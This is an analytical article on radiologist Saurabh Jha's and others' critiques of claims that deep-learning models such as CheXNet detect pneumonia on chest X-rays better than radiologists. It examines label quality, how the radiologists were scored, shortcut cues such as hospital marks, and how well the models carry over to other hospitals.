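# Saurabh Jha's criticism of claims that deep learning matches or beats radiologists

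## The CheXNet claim and Jha's view of AI in radiology

Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has written about artificial intelligence in medical imaging since 2016. Some of that writing is about studies in which researchers train a deep-learning model (software that learns to sort images from many examples), compare its answers with those of a few radiologists, and report that the model matched or beat them.

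A prominent case dates from 14 November 2017, when researchers at Stanford University posted a paper on CheXNet, a model that looks for pneumonia on chest radiographs. These are X-ray images, which flatten the three-dimensional chest into two dimensions. The next day, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist whose group had built the model, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs and wrote, "We can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists." BigDATAwire's *AI Excels at Detecting Pneumonia in X-Rays* reproduced the tweet with its date. Jha's published essays address this type of claim but do not name CheXNet or the tweet.

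### The measures of accuracy

A reader of radiographs, whether doctor or model, can go wrong by missing a sick patient or by raising the alarm over a healthy one. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader correctly calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly calls healthy. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct. It falls as the disease becomes rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the total. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which stays low if either of them is low:

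F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) / (PPV + sensitivity)

Suppose 10 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and a model flags 12 patients, 6 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 60%, its specificity 93% (84 of the 90 healthy patients), its positive predictive value 50% and its F1 score about 0.55. A model that never flagged anyone would be right about 90 of the 100 patients but have an F1 score of zero, which is why the F1 score is useful when a disease is rare.

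A model like CheXNet gives each image a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as positive. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, so the model catches more disease, but it reduces specificity, so there are more false alarms. Jha (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Tuberculosis*, likens moving the threshold to adjusting the brightness of an image, and compares the resulting settings to the range of radiologists, from the "swashbuckling under caller" to the over-caller afraid of his own shadow. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who answers only yes or no is a single point on the same plot. Jha (2019),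 in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Tuberculosis, Part 1*, explains that nobody should expect perfection on chest radiographs, because normal structures obscure disease.

All these figures depend on the ground truth, the answer the scorer treats as correct. Jha says it "simply means what the patient has". With pneumonia on a radiograph, usually nobody knows that for certain, and the Stanford team used radiologists' opinions instead.

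### How the Stanford team built and tested CheXNet

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) used ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. Software had assigned each image up to 14 labels by searching the radiologists' written reports. *CheXNet* counted every image with a pneumonia label as a positive example and every other image as a negative one. The negatives included images with a label for consolidation, a white area in the lung that pneumonia often causes, but no pneumonia label.

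The network has 121 layers and a "dense" design, in which layers receive the output of the ones before them, making such a deep network easier to train. The team started with the weights of a network trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that gives a single number, the estimated probability of pneumonia. They shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels before the network processed it. Jha dwells on this step in his account of another model, by the Indian start-up Qure.ai, which worked at 256 pixels. He notes that chest radiographs can be as large as 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, and that pulmonary arteries start to look like nodules at the reduced size. A 4,096 by 4,096 image has more than three hundred times as many pixels as the images CheXNet received.

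Training adjusts the network's weights so as to reduce a penalty. For an image X with label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), the penalty was

L(X, y) = −w₊ · y · log p(Y = 1 | X) − w₋ · (1 − y) · log p(Y = 0 | X)

where p is the probability that the network gives to each answer. Only one of the two terms applies to any given image, and it grows as the network puts less probability on the labelled answer. The weight w₊ is the share of negative cases in the training set and w₋ the share of positive ones, so a mistake over one of the scarce pneumonia images costs more than a mistake over one of the many others. Without such weights a network could keep its penalty low by almost never calling pneumonia.

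The team divided the patients at random into three groups, with no patient in more than one. It trained the model on 98,637 images and used another 6,351 for validation, to pick the best version. It kept the remaining 420 images, from 389 patients, for the reader study, in which doctors and the model interpreted the same images. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, labelled these images independently. One had specialist training in chest imaging. The radiologists had no information about the patients and did not know how common pneumonia was in the set.

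Each image then had five answers, four from radiologists and one from CheXNet. In the final version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist and CheXNet against each of the other four and averaged the four F1 scores. A radiologist's average therefore reflects agreement with CheXNet as well as with the other three radiologists.

| Reader | F1 score | 95% confidence interval |
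|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 | 0.309 to 0.453 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 | 0.282 to 0.428 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 | 0.291 to 0.435 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 | 0.390 to 0.492 |
| Radiologist average | 0.387 | 0.330 to 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 | 0.387 to 0.481 |

The fourth radiologist scored slightly above the model. The claim of superiority is based on the radiologists' average score, which the team estimated the model beat by 0.051, with a confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084. They called the difference statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, though its lower end is very close to zero. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the 420 images 10,000 times, always with the same four radiologists, so it doesn't show how CheXNet would compare with four others.

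The first version of the paper made a broader comparison than the final one. BigDATAwire reported that week that CheXNet had outperformed the average radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity, and printed a plot with the radiologists as crosses beside the model's curve. The ground truth was then a majority vote. The Stanford ML Group still describes on its project page how it judged each radiologist by the vote of the other three, and the model by the vote of each possible trio. In Stanford's press release, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Kubota (2017) wrote that the model had outperformed the four individual radiologists, and explained this as agreeing more often with the majority. The abstract of the final version reports only that CheXNet "exceeds average radiologist performance on the F1 metric", which is a much narrower claim than being better on both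 sensitivity and specificity, or better than each of the four. However, the abstract still opens with a model that detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

In a second experiment, which did not involve radiologists, Rajpurkar and colleagues retrained the network to report all 14 labels at once. They tested it on a fifth of the full collection, using the labels from the reports as ground truth. Its AUC was higher than the best published result for every label. For pneumonia, the AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.768, a large gain but still the second-lowest of the model's 14 scores. For emphysema, it reached 0.937. The team also made heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer. For each disease, they multiplied the network's final feature maps by their weights for that disease, summed the results and enlarged the sum to cover the radiograph.

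### The developers' case and the reaction to the tweet

A serious argument for CheXNet, which does not depend on the tweet, starts with how poorly radiologists agree about pneumonia, whose appearance on a radiograph is often vague and overlaps with other conditions. The team's own figures show this disagreement. An F1 score is the same whichever of two readers supplies the ground truth, so the scores in the table are averages of agreement between pairs. Calculating from those scores, two radiologists agreed with each other at about 0.37 on average, while the model agreed with the radiologists at 0.435. If specialists differ this much, a consistent second opinion could be worth having. Matthew Lungren, a radiologist and co-author, told Kubota that the aim was a model "to aid in the interpretation task" and reduce errors that come from the limits of human perception.

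Rajpurkar and colleagues also cite a World Health Organization estimate that two thirds of the world's population lacks access to radiology diagnostics, and they point out that places with X-ray machines may still have nobody to interpret the images. Jha's reporting from India supports them. A chest physician at a hospital in Vellore told him that radiographs there had gone unread for several weeks, including some that showed a collapsed lung or lung cancer. In such a place, a model only has to be better than no reader, rather than better than Stanford academics, and this is a lower standard than the one in Ng's tweet.

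The speed of the work also counted in the developers' favour. The National Institutes of Health released the images on 26 September 2017. According to Kubota, the Stanford group beat the best earlier results on 10 of the 14 labels within a week, and on all 14 in just over a month.

The paper also describes the limits of the comparison more carefully than the publicity did. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that neither the model nor the radiologists saw a side view, which is needed for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses, and that neither had the patient's history, without which radiologists perform worse. Radiologists normally work with a history, and the tweet did not mention that these radiologists had none.

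The verb in the tweet caused trouble too. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, which a doctor makes from symptoms, examination and tests as well as from the image. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist who published an analysis of CheXNet in January 2018, held that the team had kept to the word "detection" and that Ng should have known better than to write "diagnose", as Practical Patient Care reports. This is a little generous to the paper, where the caption under one radiograph has the model arriving at "the pneumonia diagnosis". The same month a journal club of radiologists and AI practitioners took CheXNet as its subject, and 347 people registered, according to Gichoya and Borstelmann, in *Will the computer see you now?*

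Some of the audience took the question about jobs literally. In December 2017 Ng shared a letter from a doctor three years into radiology training who asked, "Should I quit and do something else?" Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017) reported that Ng passed the question on to the AI community.

The next radiology model from Ng's group looked for abnormalities on bone radiographs, using a 169-layer network and a new Stanford collection of 40,561 images. In a tweet that Synced's *Andrew Ng, Lior Pachter & Gary Marcus Twitter Joust on AI Radiology* quotes, Ng called its performance comparable to that of the best radiologist on fingers and wrists, but lower on the elbow, forearm, hand, humerus and shoulder. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech, pointed out that this contradicted the CheXNet tweet. He also recalled his former student Harold Pimentel's comment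 on the earlier tweet, "let's agree to be a bit more responsible with our ledes". The psychologist Gary Marcus said that overhyping was perhaps becoming a habit of Ng's.

Pachter's point has force, though the two tweets don't contradict each other, since a model can do well on lungs and badly on elbows. But Ng's standard of comparison changed. For bones, he compared the model with the best radiologist, body part by body part. Had he applied that standard to CheXNet, he would have had to report, based on the final table, that the model did as well as the best of four radiologists, or slightly worse.

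Eric Topol, a cardiologist, made almost the same objection in that exchange. He wrote that CheXNet had "at best, matched 4 academic radiologists" and asked whether four people could represent a profession. Jha did not sign the objection, although he and Topol had by then co-authored two papers about AI.

### Jha on the work AI will take over

The first of those papers appeared in *JAMA* in late 2016, a year before the tweet. Jha and Topol argued that radiologists who want to avoid replacement "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers", a line quoted in HealthManagement's summary, *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'* (2016). They said radiologists should identify the cognitively simple parts of their work and give them to AI. Their example was screening for lung cancer on CT, which is not a trivial task. They also proposed merging radiology with pathology,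 the specialty that examines tissue, into a single discipline of "information specialists". These doctors would leave most of the looking to software. They would judge which of its results mattered, advise on whether another test was worth doing, and put the answer together for the treating doctor. According to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?*, Jha and Topol thought one such specialist could handle screening for an entire African town.

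In Diagnostic Imaging's interview *The Radiology-Pathology Merger* (2016), Jha said that machine learning had made exponential progress over three or four years and that much of what radiologists do "doesn't require a high level of cognitive work". Reading a chest radiograph used to be an art, he said, because the image showed so little and somebody had to be willing to be subjective. CT shows more, in thousands of images, and leaves less to judgement, so he thought reading it was ripe for automation. On that view, the Stanford team chose one of the harder tasks on which to prove CheXNet superior to radiologists, since diagnosing pneumonia on a radiograph is about as subjective as radiology gets.

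Jha did not keep strictly to this distinction. His second paper with Topol, which the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* put online on 2 February 2018, eleven weeks after Ng's tweet, includes portable chest radiographs among the studies that AI might come to interpret. AuntMinnie reported that, until AI could do so, Jha and Topol wanted radiologists to "outsource tasks such as interpretation of portable radiographs" to cheaper staff such as technologists. Trainees would read fewer of these images and would not need to be as good at reading them as their predecessors were. They would spend the time learning to combine imaging with genetic, laboratory and other data. Jha and Topol expected the change to take about 15 years.

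The tone had darkened by 2021, when the *American Journal of Roentgenology* ran a pair of opposed articles on whether AI that interprets images would be radiology's friend or foe. Randy Miles and Constance Lehman argued that it would be a friend, because it would cut errors and free radiologists for patients, procedures and teaching. Jha and Frank Lexa, a radiologist in Pittsburgh, argued that it would be a foe. According to Ridley's summary in *AI for image interpretation*, they thought radiologists would gladly give up the dullest tenth of their work, but that if AI can do 10% of the job, there is no reason it should not later do 20%, then 30%, then 40%. They expected "a slow incremental takeover" that many would barely notice. Once AI did around half of the work, independent practices would have no reason to hire and corporate ones would want fewer radiologists. Other specialists, such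 as neurologists, might buy the software and do without radiologists altogether.

The forecast about jobs has not come true so far. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is growing, and also that AI now matches or exceeds their performance. A counterpoint article argues one side, so Jha may have held the position less firmly than he argued it. Still, the argument only makes sense from someone who assumes that the software works and will keep improving. Jha disagrees with Ng about whether the evidence shows that a given model has already reached radiologists' level, and about what follows if it has.

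Jha had this concern from the start. In the 2016 interview with Diagnostic Imaging, alongside the talk of exponential progress, he called for robust regulation to establish whether an AI product does what its makers claim. He also asked what chance a healthy person would have of being "misdiagnosed as unhealthy". The question fits his research interests, which his University of Pennsylvania profile says include uncertainty in medicine and overdiagnosis, the detection of conditions that would never have harmed the patient.

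In his two essays on Qure.ai, Jha applies the same scepticism to forecasts made around 2016, during what he calls "peak AI euphoria". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had advised medicine to stop training radiologists. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel had warned of an existential threat to the profession, and the investor Vinod Khosla expected algorithms to replace 80% of doctors. In the second essay, Jha says he thinks the weakest step is the leap from telling cats from dogs in photographs to reading scans. Besides the loss of resolution, he objects that a network looking for a cat can ignore the sofa it sits on, but a chest radiograph has no such background, and a reader who finds an opacity in one lobe must still search the others.

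Neither objection rules out a network learning to read chest radiographs, and Jha describes one that did in the same essay. Qure.ai tested its model on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data, with three radiologists voting on the correct answer for each image. The model reached an AUC of 0.92 at separating abnormal radiographs from normal ones, and Jha gives it "straight As". The individual radiologists did better still, but Jha doesn't count that in his profession's favor. He notes that they were bound to do better because their own readings were part of the ground truth.

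## What the labels mean and how radiologists were scored

Qure.ai used radiologists' readings as the truth because it had no better standard. Jha explains why in his second essay on the company. A patient's radiograph has "two truths", the finding and the disease. The finding is what is visible, such as consolidation, and the disease is its cause, such as pneumonia. Radiologists see the finding and infer the disease, and Jha calls this inference "guesswork". Doctors need it because they prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia, not for consolidation. But bleeding or a collapsed part of the lung can look just like an infection, and doctors won't remove lung tissue just to check a radiologist's reading.

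He adds that training models on findings is practical, because a network needs many examples and there are far more cases of consolidation than of any one disease that causes it, such as legionella pneumonia. Qure.ai chose nine terms from the glossary of the Fleischner Society, a body that standardises the vocabulary of chest imaging. The terms included consolidation, nodule and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but not pneumonia.

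The Stanford team trained CheXNet mainly to detect pneumonia, a diagnosis that radiologists infer partly from the patient's history. An image labelled only "consolidation" counted as negative, but it could look the same as a positive one, and the difference could lie in the history. Rajpurkar and colleagues themselves point out that a radiologist who sees an abnormality and knows the patient has a fever and cough may properly write "pneumonia" where another would use a vaguer term. CheXNet never received the history, so part of what it had to predict was not in the image.

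### From reports to labels

Qure.ai had 2.5 million radiographs from nearly fifty centres, too many to label by hand, so it wrote software to search the reports for the nine terms and their synonyms. The software also had to recognise negation, so that "no pneumonia" did not count as pneumonia. The engineers wrote about 2,500 rules by hand. Having a program learn the rules from examples would have been faster, but they wanted to be able to use qualifiers such as "vague" and "persistent" later. One of the first rules treated "pneumonia unlikely" as "normal", so the label did not record any doubt the radiologist had.

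Radiologists also use the same words differently. According to Jha, one writes "opacity" for every abnormal whiteness, another writes "consolidation" only when he suspects pneumonia, and a third uses "infiltrate" for viral pneumonia and "consolidation" for bacterial. When the corner between the lung and the diaphragm looks blunted, Jha himself sometimes reports an effusion, sometimes only describes the blunting and sometimes ignores it. Software that extracted every word correctly would still give the same appearance three different labels.

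To test the software, radiologists checked 1,930 reports by hand without knowing its labels. Its sensitivity and specificity ranged from 93% to 100% across findings. For "normal", sensitivity was 94% and specificity 100%, so out of 10,000 reports that a radiologist meant as normal, the software would label 600 as abnormal. Jha attributes these errors to radiologists hedging more in their reports when they believe an image is normal. He also says that none of 10,000 abnormal reports would be labeled normal, which is more than this check can establish. Even if all 1,930 reports had been abnormal, a perfect result would be compatible with a true error rate of about 16 in 10,000. A larger limitation is that the check compared the software only with the reports, so it could not show whether the reports were right about the patients.

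*CheXpert* (2019) describes Stanford's next large collection, which shows how often radiologists hedge. Its software could label a finding as positive, negative or uncertain. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Label | Positive | Uncertain | Uncertain as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 92,669 | 4,341 | 4% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 48,905 | 11,571 | 19% |
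| Consolidation | 12,730 | 23,976 | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 4,576 | 15,658 | 77% |

Pneumonia, which *CheXpert* kept as a label "despite being a clinical diagnosis", is marked uncertain more than three times as often as positive. This supports Jha, but radiologists hedge almost as much about consolidation, which is a finding, so restricting labels to findings doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Radiologists hedge less about "opacity", probably because the word commits them to so little.

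ChestX-ray14, the dataset used for CheXNet, had only yes-or-no labels. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who then published as Luke, tested them more thoroughly than any other radiologist, and her work is independent of Jha's. In her first critique, posted on 18 December 2017, she argued that research on the dataset could not support valid medical claims without much more justification. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces one of the critique's illustrations, a set of images labelled as atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), with red boxes around the wrongly labelled ones and orange boxes around the doubtful ones.

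The published version, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), reported a visual check of about 700 cases. The positive predictive value was 50% to 60% for the pneumonia label and 10% to 14% for the emphysema label. The pneumonia figure was higher than the 30% to 40% that Gichoya and Borstelmann had attributed to Oakden-Rayner in January 2018. Both are far below the accuracy of over 90% claimed for the text-mining software.

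Some of these errors come from the reports themselves. A radiologist writes for the doctor who ordered the image and already knows much of what it shows. Gichoya and Borstelmann give the example of an intensive-care patient with a breathing tube, a chest drain and a central line, whose report may say only "stable lines and tubes". Software may then label the image as having no findings. Oakden-Rayner's check also has a weakness, because it compares one radiologist's reading of an image with a report by another, who may have known more about the patient.

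The developers answered the criticism well. Rajpurkar told Practical Patient Care that most of the concerns were resolved because Stanford radiologists, rather than software, had labelled the test images. His co-author Jeremy Irvin said CheXNet was evidence that a network can learn from noisy data. Jha agrees about occasional errors, saying that AI "thrives on noise" as long as it isn't misled too often.

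A figure in Oakden-Rayner's paper also supports their case. Measured against radiologists, the original labels had an F1 score of 0.288, while the radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44. CheXNet was trained on labels of that quality but scored 0.435, so its readings were evidently better than the labels it learned from.

Oakden-Rayner (2021), however, in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, distinguishes random errors, which networks tolerate well, from errors that depend on the label or the content of the image. The second kind does more damage and is common in medicine. If reports routinely leave out the drains of intensive-care patients, the network is trained on the same omission thousands of times and learns it as a rule. When the test labels come from the same kind of report, they contain the same omission, and the network is marked correct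 for reproducing it. Rajpurkar's reply therefore applies to the reader study, but not to the experiment with all 14 labels, where the ground truth came from reports.

### Radiologists as each other's ground truth

Having radiologists label the test images gets rid of the errors in the reports. It also means that a radiologist's score measures agreement with colleagues. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, which a CT scan and a sputum culture later confirm, and only one of four radiologists sees it on the radiograph. The first version of *CheXNet* judged each radiologist by the majority vote of the other three, which gives this result:

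| Radiologist | Answer | Vote of the other three | Mark | Right about the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | No pneumonia, 3 to 0 | Wrong | Yes |
| B | No pneumonia | No pneumonia, 2 to 1 | Right | No |
| C | No pneumonia | No pneumonia, 2 to 1 | Right | No |
| D | No pneumonia | No pneumonia, 2 to 1 | Right | No |

A model that also missed the pneumonia would be scored as correct every time, because most of any three of the four radiologists missed it too. If B had agreed with A, the radiologists would have split two against two. Each would then have disagreed with the majority of the other three, so all four would have been scored as wrong, whether or not the patient had pneumonia.

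Something close to the first case happened in Qure.ai's vote among three radiologists. Jha reproduces a radiograph on which the model and one radiologist reported an opacity but the other two did not, so the model's answer was counted as a false positive. Jha looked at the image and describes the increase in density as "subtle but real".

His remark that the radiologists outscored the model because they were "part of the truth" follows from the same arithmetic. When two of the three voters disagree, the third casts the deciding vote and is always scored as correct. If each voter's partners disagree on 15 images out of 100, that voter gets those 15 right regardless of skill. The model has no vote, so it doesn't get this advantage.

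Agreement among radiologists also limits how well a model can appear to do. Qure.ai's radiologists had a rule that a heart is enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest, and they agreed on this finding 92% of the time. The model's AUC for it was 0.96. The radiologists agreed 85% of the time on whether a radiograph was normal, and the AUC for that was 0.92. Jha notes that the model would look smarter if all radiologists called every blunted corner an effusion. Its score would rise even though nobody knew more about the patients.

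When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the vote with comparisons between pairs, they scored each radiologist partly against the model's own answers. This helped the radiologists, because scoring them only against one another would have lowered their average and widened the model's lead to about 0.065.

CheXNet's higher F1 score may come from being a typical reader rather than from recognising more pneumonia. A reader without strong habits will tend to agree with each radiologist more often than the radiologists, who all have habits of their own, agree with each other. A network trained on the reports of many radiologists could well be that sort of reader. Without an outside test for pneumonia, the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Gichoya and Borstelmann identify the radiologist who scored highest, at 0.442, as the one with specialist training in chest imaging. This is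 a small sign that the scores did reflect skill, though with four radiologists it would happen by luck one time in four.

The original comparison had another flaw in how it averaged the radiologists' scores. AuntMinnie's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?* reported an AUC of 0.788 for that version, and quoted the developers as saying that each of the four radiologists, and their average, lay below the model's curve. If one cautious radiologist has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and another who over-calls has 90% and 65%, their average is 75% and 80%. Receiver operating characteristic curves normally bulge outwards, so a model whose curve passes through both radiologists might have a sensitivity of 82% at a specificity of 80%. It would beat the "average radiologist" without being better than either. Averaging exaggerated the gap in the early result but can't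 explain all of it, since the individual radiologists were below the curve too. Oakden-Rayner later wrote a paper with Lyle Palmer, included in the 2021 thesis, on how to estimate average human performance.

By the January 2018 journal club, Oakden-Rayner had discussed the method with the Stanford team and was much more positive about CheXNet than she had been about the dataset in her December post. Gichoya and Borstelmann report that she praised the developers for being open and willing to correct a flaw in the paper that had disadvantaged the radiologists. She still had doubts about the labels, and asked whether "pneumonia" meant pneumonia on the image or pneumonia in the patient. A patient with a weak immune system can have pneumonia and a clear radiograph, and a model that answers "no pneumonia" would then be right about the image but wrong about the patient.

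### Specialist panels and adjudicated labels

The developers' best answer was a second study, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), which tested a successor called CheXNeXt on 420 radiographs. Three chest specialists set the ground truth by majority vote. The readers were nine other doctors from three institutions, six of them qualified radiologists and three senior trainees, so unlike in the first study, no reader helped set the ground truth. The team fitted a curve through the nine readers' results, instead of averaging them, and compared its AUC with the model's.

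CheXNeXt did better than the readers on atelectasis, worse on an enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia, and about the same on the other ten labels, including pneumonia. On pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.851 and the readers' was 0.823, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.087 to 0.125. A year after the tweet, with more readers and a fairer comparison, the same group had evidence that its model was roughly as good as radiologists at detecting pneumonia, but it no longer had evidence that the model was better.

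The emphysema result supports Oakden-Rayner's concern about the labels. When the ground truth came from reports, CheXNet scored highest on emphysema, with an AUC of 0.937, although she found that few of the emphysema labels were correct. When specialists supplied the ground truth, CheXNeXt's AUC was 0.704, and that of the radiologists it was compared with was 0.911. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that emphysema is hard for a network because it affects both lungs evenly, but that doesn't explain CheXNet's high score. A simpler explanation is that CheXNet had learned to predict a faulty label. The two networks and test sets differ, and the estimate for CheXNeXt is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.833, is below CheXNet's score.

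The team had tried to repair the training labels by training a first group of networks, using them to relabel the images, and training the final networks on the result. An image was labeled positive if either the original label or the first networks' prediction was positive. This can add a diagnosis that a report left out, but it can't remove a wrong one, which is the kind of error Oakden-Rayner had found. With the new labels, the model improved on 11 of the 14 diagnoses and got worse on three.

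Terminology also affected the radiologists' scores. The qualified radiologists found only 49.5% of masses and 57.3% of nodules, but many of the masses counted as missed were lesions they had seen and called nodules. When the team merged the two labels, the radiologists' sensitivity rose to 66.7%, against 72.3% for CheXNeXt, a much smaller gap than for masses alone.

Google changed both the labels and how they were decided. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes models for four findings: collapsed lung, nodules and masses, fractures, and airspace opacity. The airspace opacity label covers the whiteness that pneumonia causes but doesn't name the disease, which is close to what Qure.ai did. Three radiologists reviewed each test image and settled their disagreements in an online discussion, which was anonymous so that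 seniority would not decide the label. Four other radiologists read the images for comparison, and the models performed at their level on all four findings, in images from the US National Institutes of Health and from Apollo Hospitals in India.

Discussion handles the case of radiologist A better than a vote does, though it can't recover findings that none of the three radiologists can see. Steiner and Shetty report that discussion often kept difficult findings that only one of the three had noticed at first, which a majority vote would have discarded.

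None of these studies answers that objection of Jha's. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no CT scans, laboratory results or tissue samples to check their specialists' readings against, and say that such a comparison was outside the study's purpose. They wanted to know whether a model could match an expert panel as well as ordinary radiologists do. They also admit that consolidation, infiltration and pneumonia overlap, but argue that recognising patterns typical of pneumonia is useful where there are no experts. Both points are reasonable, and they support a claim that the model reads radiographs much as specialists do, but not that it can "diagnose pneumonia", because nobody in either Stanford study established which patients had it.

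Researchers still use the old labels. In *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet*, Strick, Garcia and Huang (2025) rebuilt the model and looked for others that would score higher, again on ChestX-ray14. They describe the dataset's images as classified by "the presence or absence of 14 different diseases", but several of the 14, including consolidation and nodule, are findings, and all the labels come from the wording of reports. Google has released adjudicated labels for 4,374 of these images. Researchers can use them to check whether a higher score means better reading, but only for Google's four findings, which do not include pneumonia.

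## Whether a high test score carries over to other hospitals

Jha describes three stages in a model's development: training on labelled images, validation on other images from the same source, and a test on images from somewhere else. CheXNet's training and test images both came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so by Jha's definition the study stopped at validation. Computer scientists often use "test" more broadly, for any images the model did not train on.

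Jha wants models tested at other hospitals because of overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training images so closely that it does worse on others. He applies the term to whole hospitals, because their machines, settings and patients differ slightly and a model that has adapted to one hospital may not work well at another.

### The "PA" mark

Qure.ai's engineers were suspicious when their model, which had an AUC of 0.84, reached an AUC of 1 on radiographs from a new hospital. Preetham Sreenivas, who led the project, told Jha that the score should have dropped, and concluded that "the problem must be the data". The perfect score was also suspicious because radiologists disagree too often for a model that judged only the lungs to match every one of their reports.

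That night the engineers began searching a few thousand normal and a few thousand abnormal radiographs for the cause. Jha, who was with them, guessed that the hospital's radiologists all reported blunted lung corners the same way. Tarun Raj, one of the engineers, suspected the technical data stored with each image. At around the fiftieth radiograph, Raj noticed that the abnormal ones had "PA" written on them and the normal ones did not. "PA" usually stands for posteroanterior, the standard view in which the beam passes from back to front, but this hospital used it to keep track of abnormal cases. The other engineers checked and found no exceptions.

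Raj compared the model to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a clue that leads a model to the right answer but has nothing to do with the disease.

Jha doesn't explain how the model learned to associate the letters "PA" with abnormality. It can't have learned what they meant at a hospital whose images it had never processed. Either the engineers had already trained it on some of that hospital's radiographs, or the letters also accompanied abnormality elsewhere in the training data. If they had trained it on that hospital's radiographs, the perfect score did not come from a test in Jha's sense.

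### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

Better evidence comes from a controlled study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained three versions of a model with CheXNet's design, one on images from NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They tested each version on patients it had not trained on, and also on 3,807 radiographs from Indiana University's network, which none of the versions had trained on. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

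| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on the other hospital's images. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those had a pneumonia label, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

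When Zech and colleagues tested the model trained on both hospitals, it had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.805 on the two test sets separately, but 0.931 when they pooled the sets. The pooled score could be higher because the AUC compares every diseased image with every healthy one. In the pooled set, most of those pairs matched a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy patient from NIH, and a model could rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861.

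Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right about more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, which are much like Qure.ai's "PA". Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers only realised when they looked through the images afterwards.

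To test whether a model would exploit such differences, they assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model learned to recognise the hospital at the expense of recognising pneumonia.

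Zech and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly even on new patients from its own hospital, but a shortcut works just as well on those patients, so a test at the same hospital can't reveal it. Some shortcuts would even work at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can identify collapsed lungs by looking for drains. It might score well at any hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a drain yet.

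The results are weaker evidence against CheXNet than against the pooled model. CheXNet was trained on one hospital's images, so it couldn't have learned to rely on differences between hospitals, and its drop from 0.750 to 0.695 is moderate. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the software at Mount Sinai labeled images as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. No radiologists read the images for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether they or CheXNet would have done better at Mount Sinai.

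### Fifty versions of CheXNet

A model's AUC can also stay stable while its predictions for individual patients change a lot. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained CheXNet 50 times on the same NIH images, changing only the random seed, which here set the order in which the network received the images. The AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760, and about 95% of the versions fell within a range 0.023 wide.

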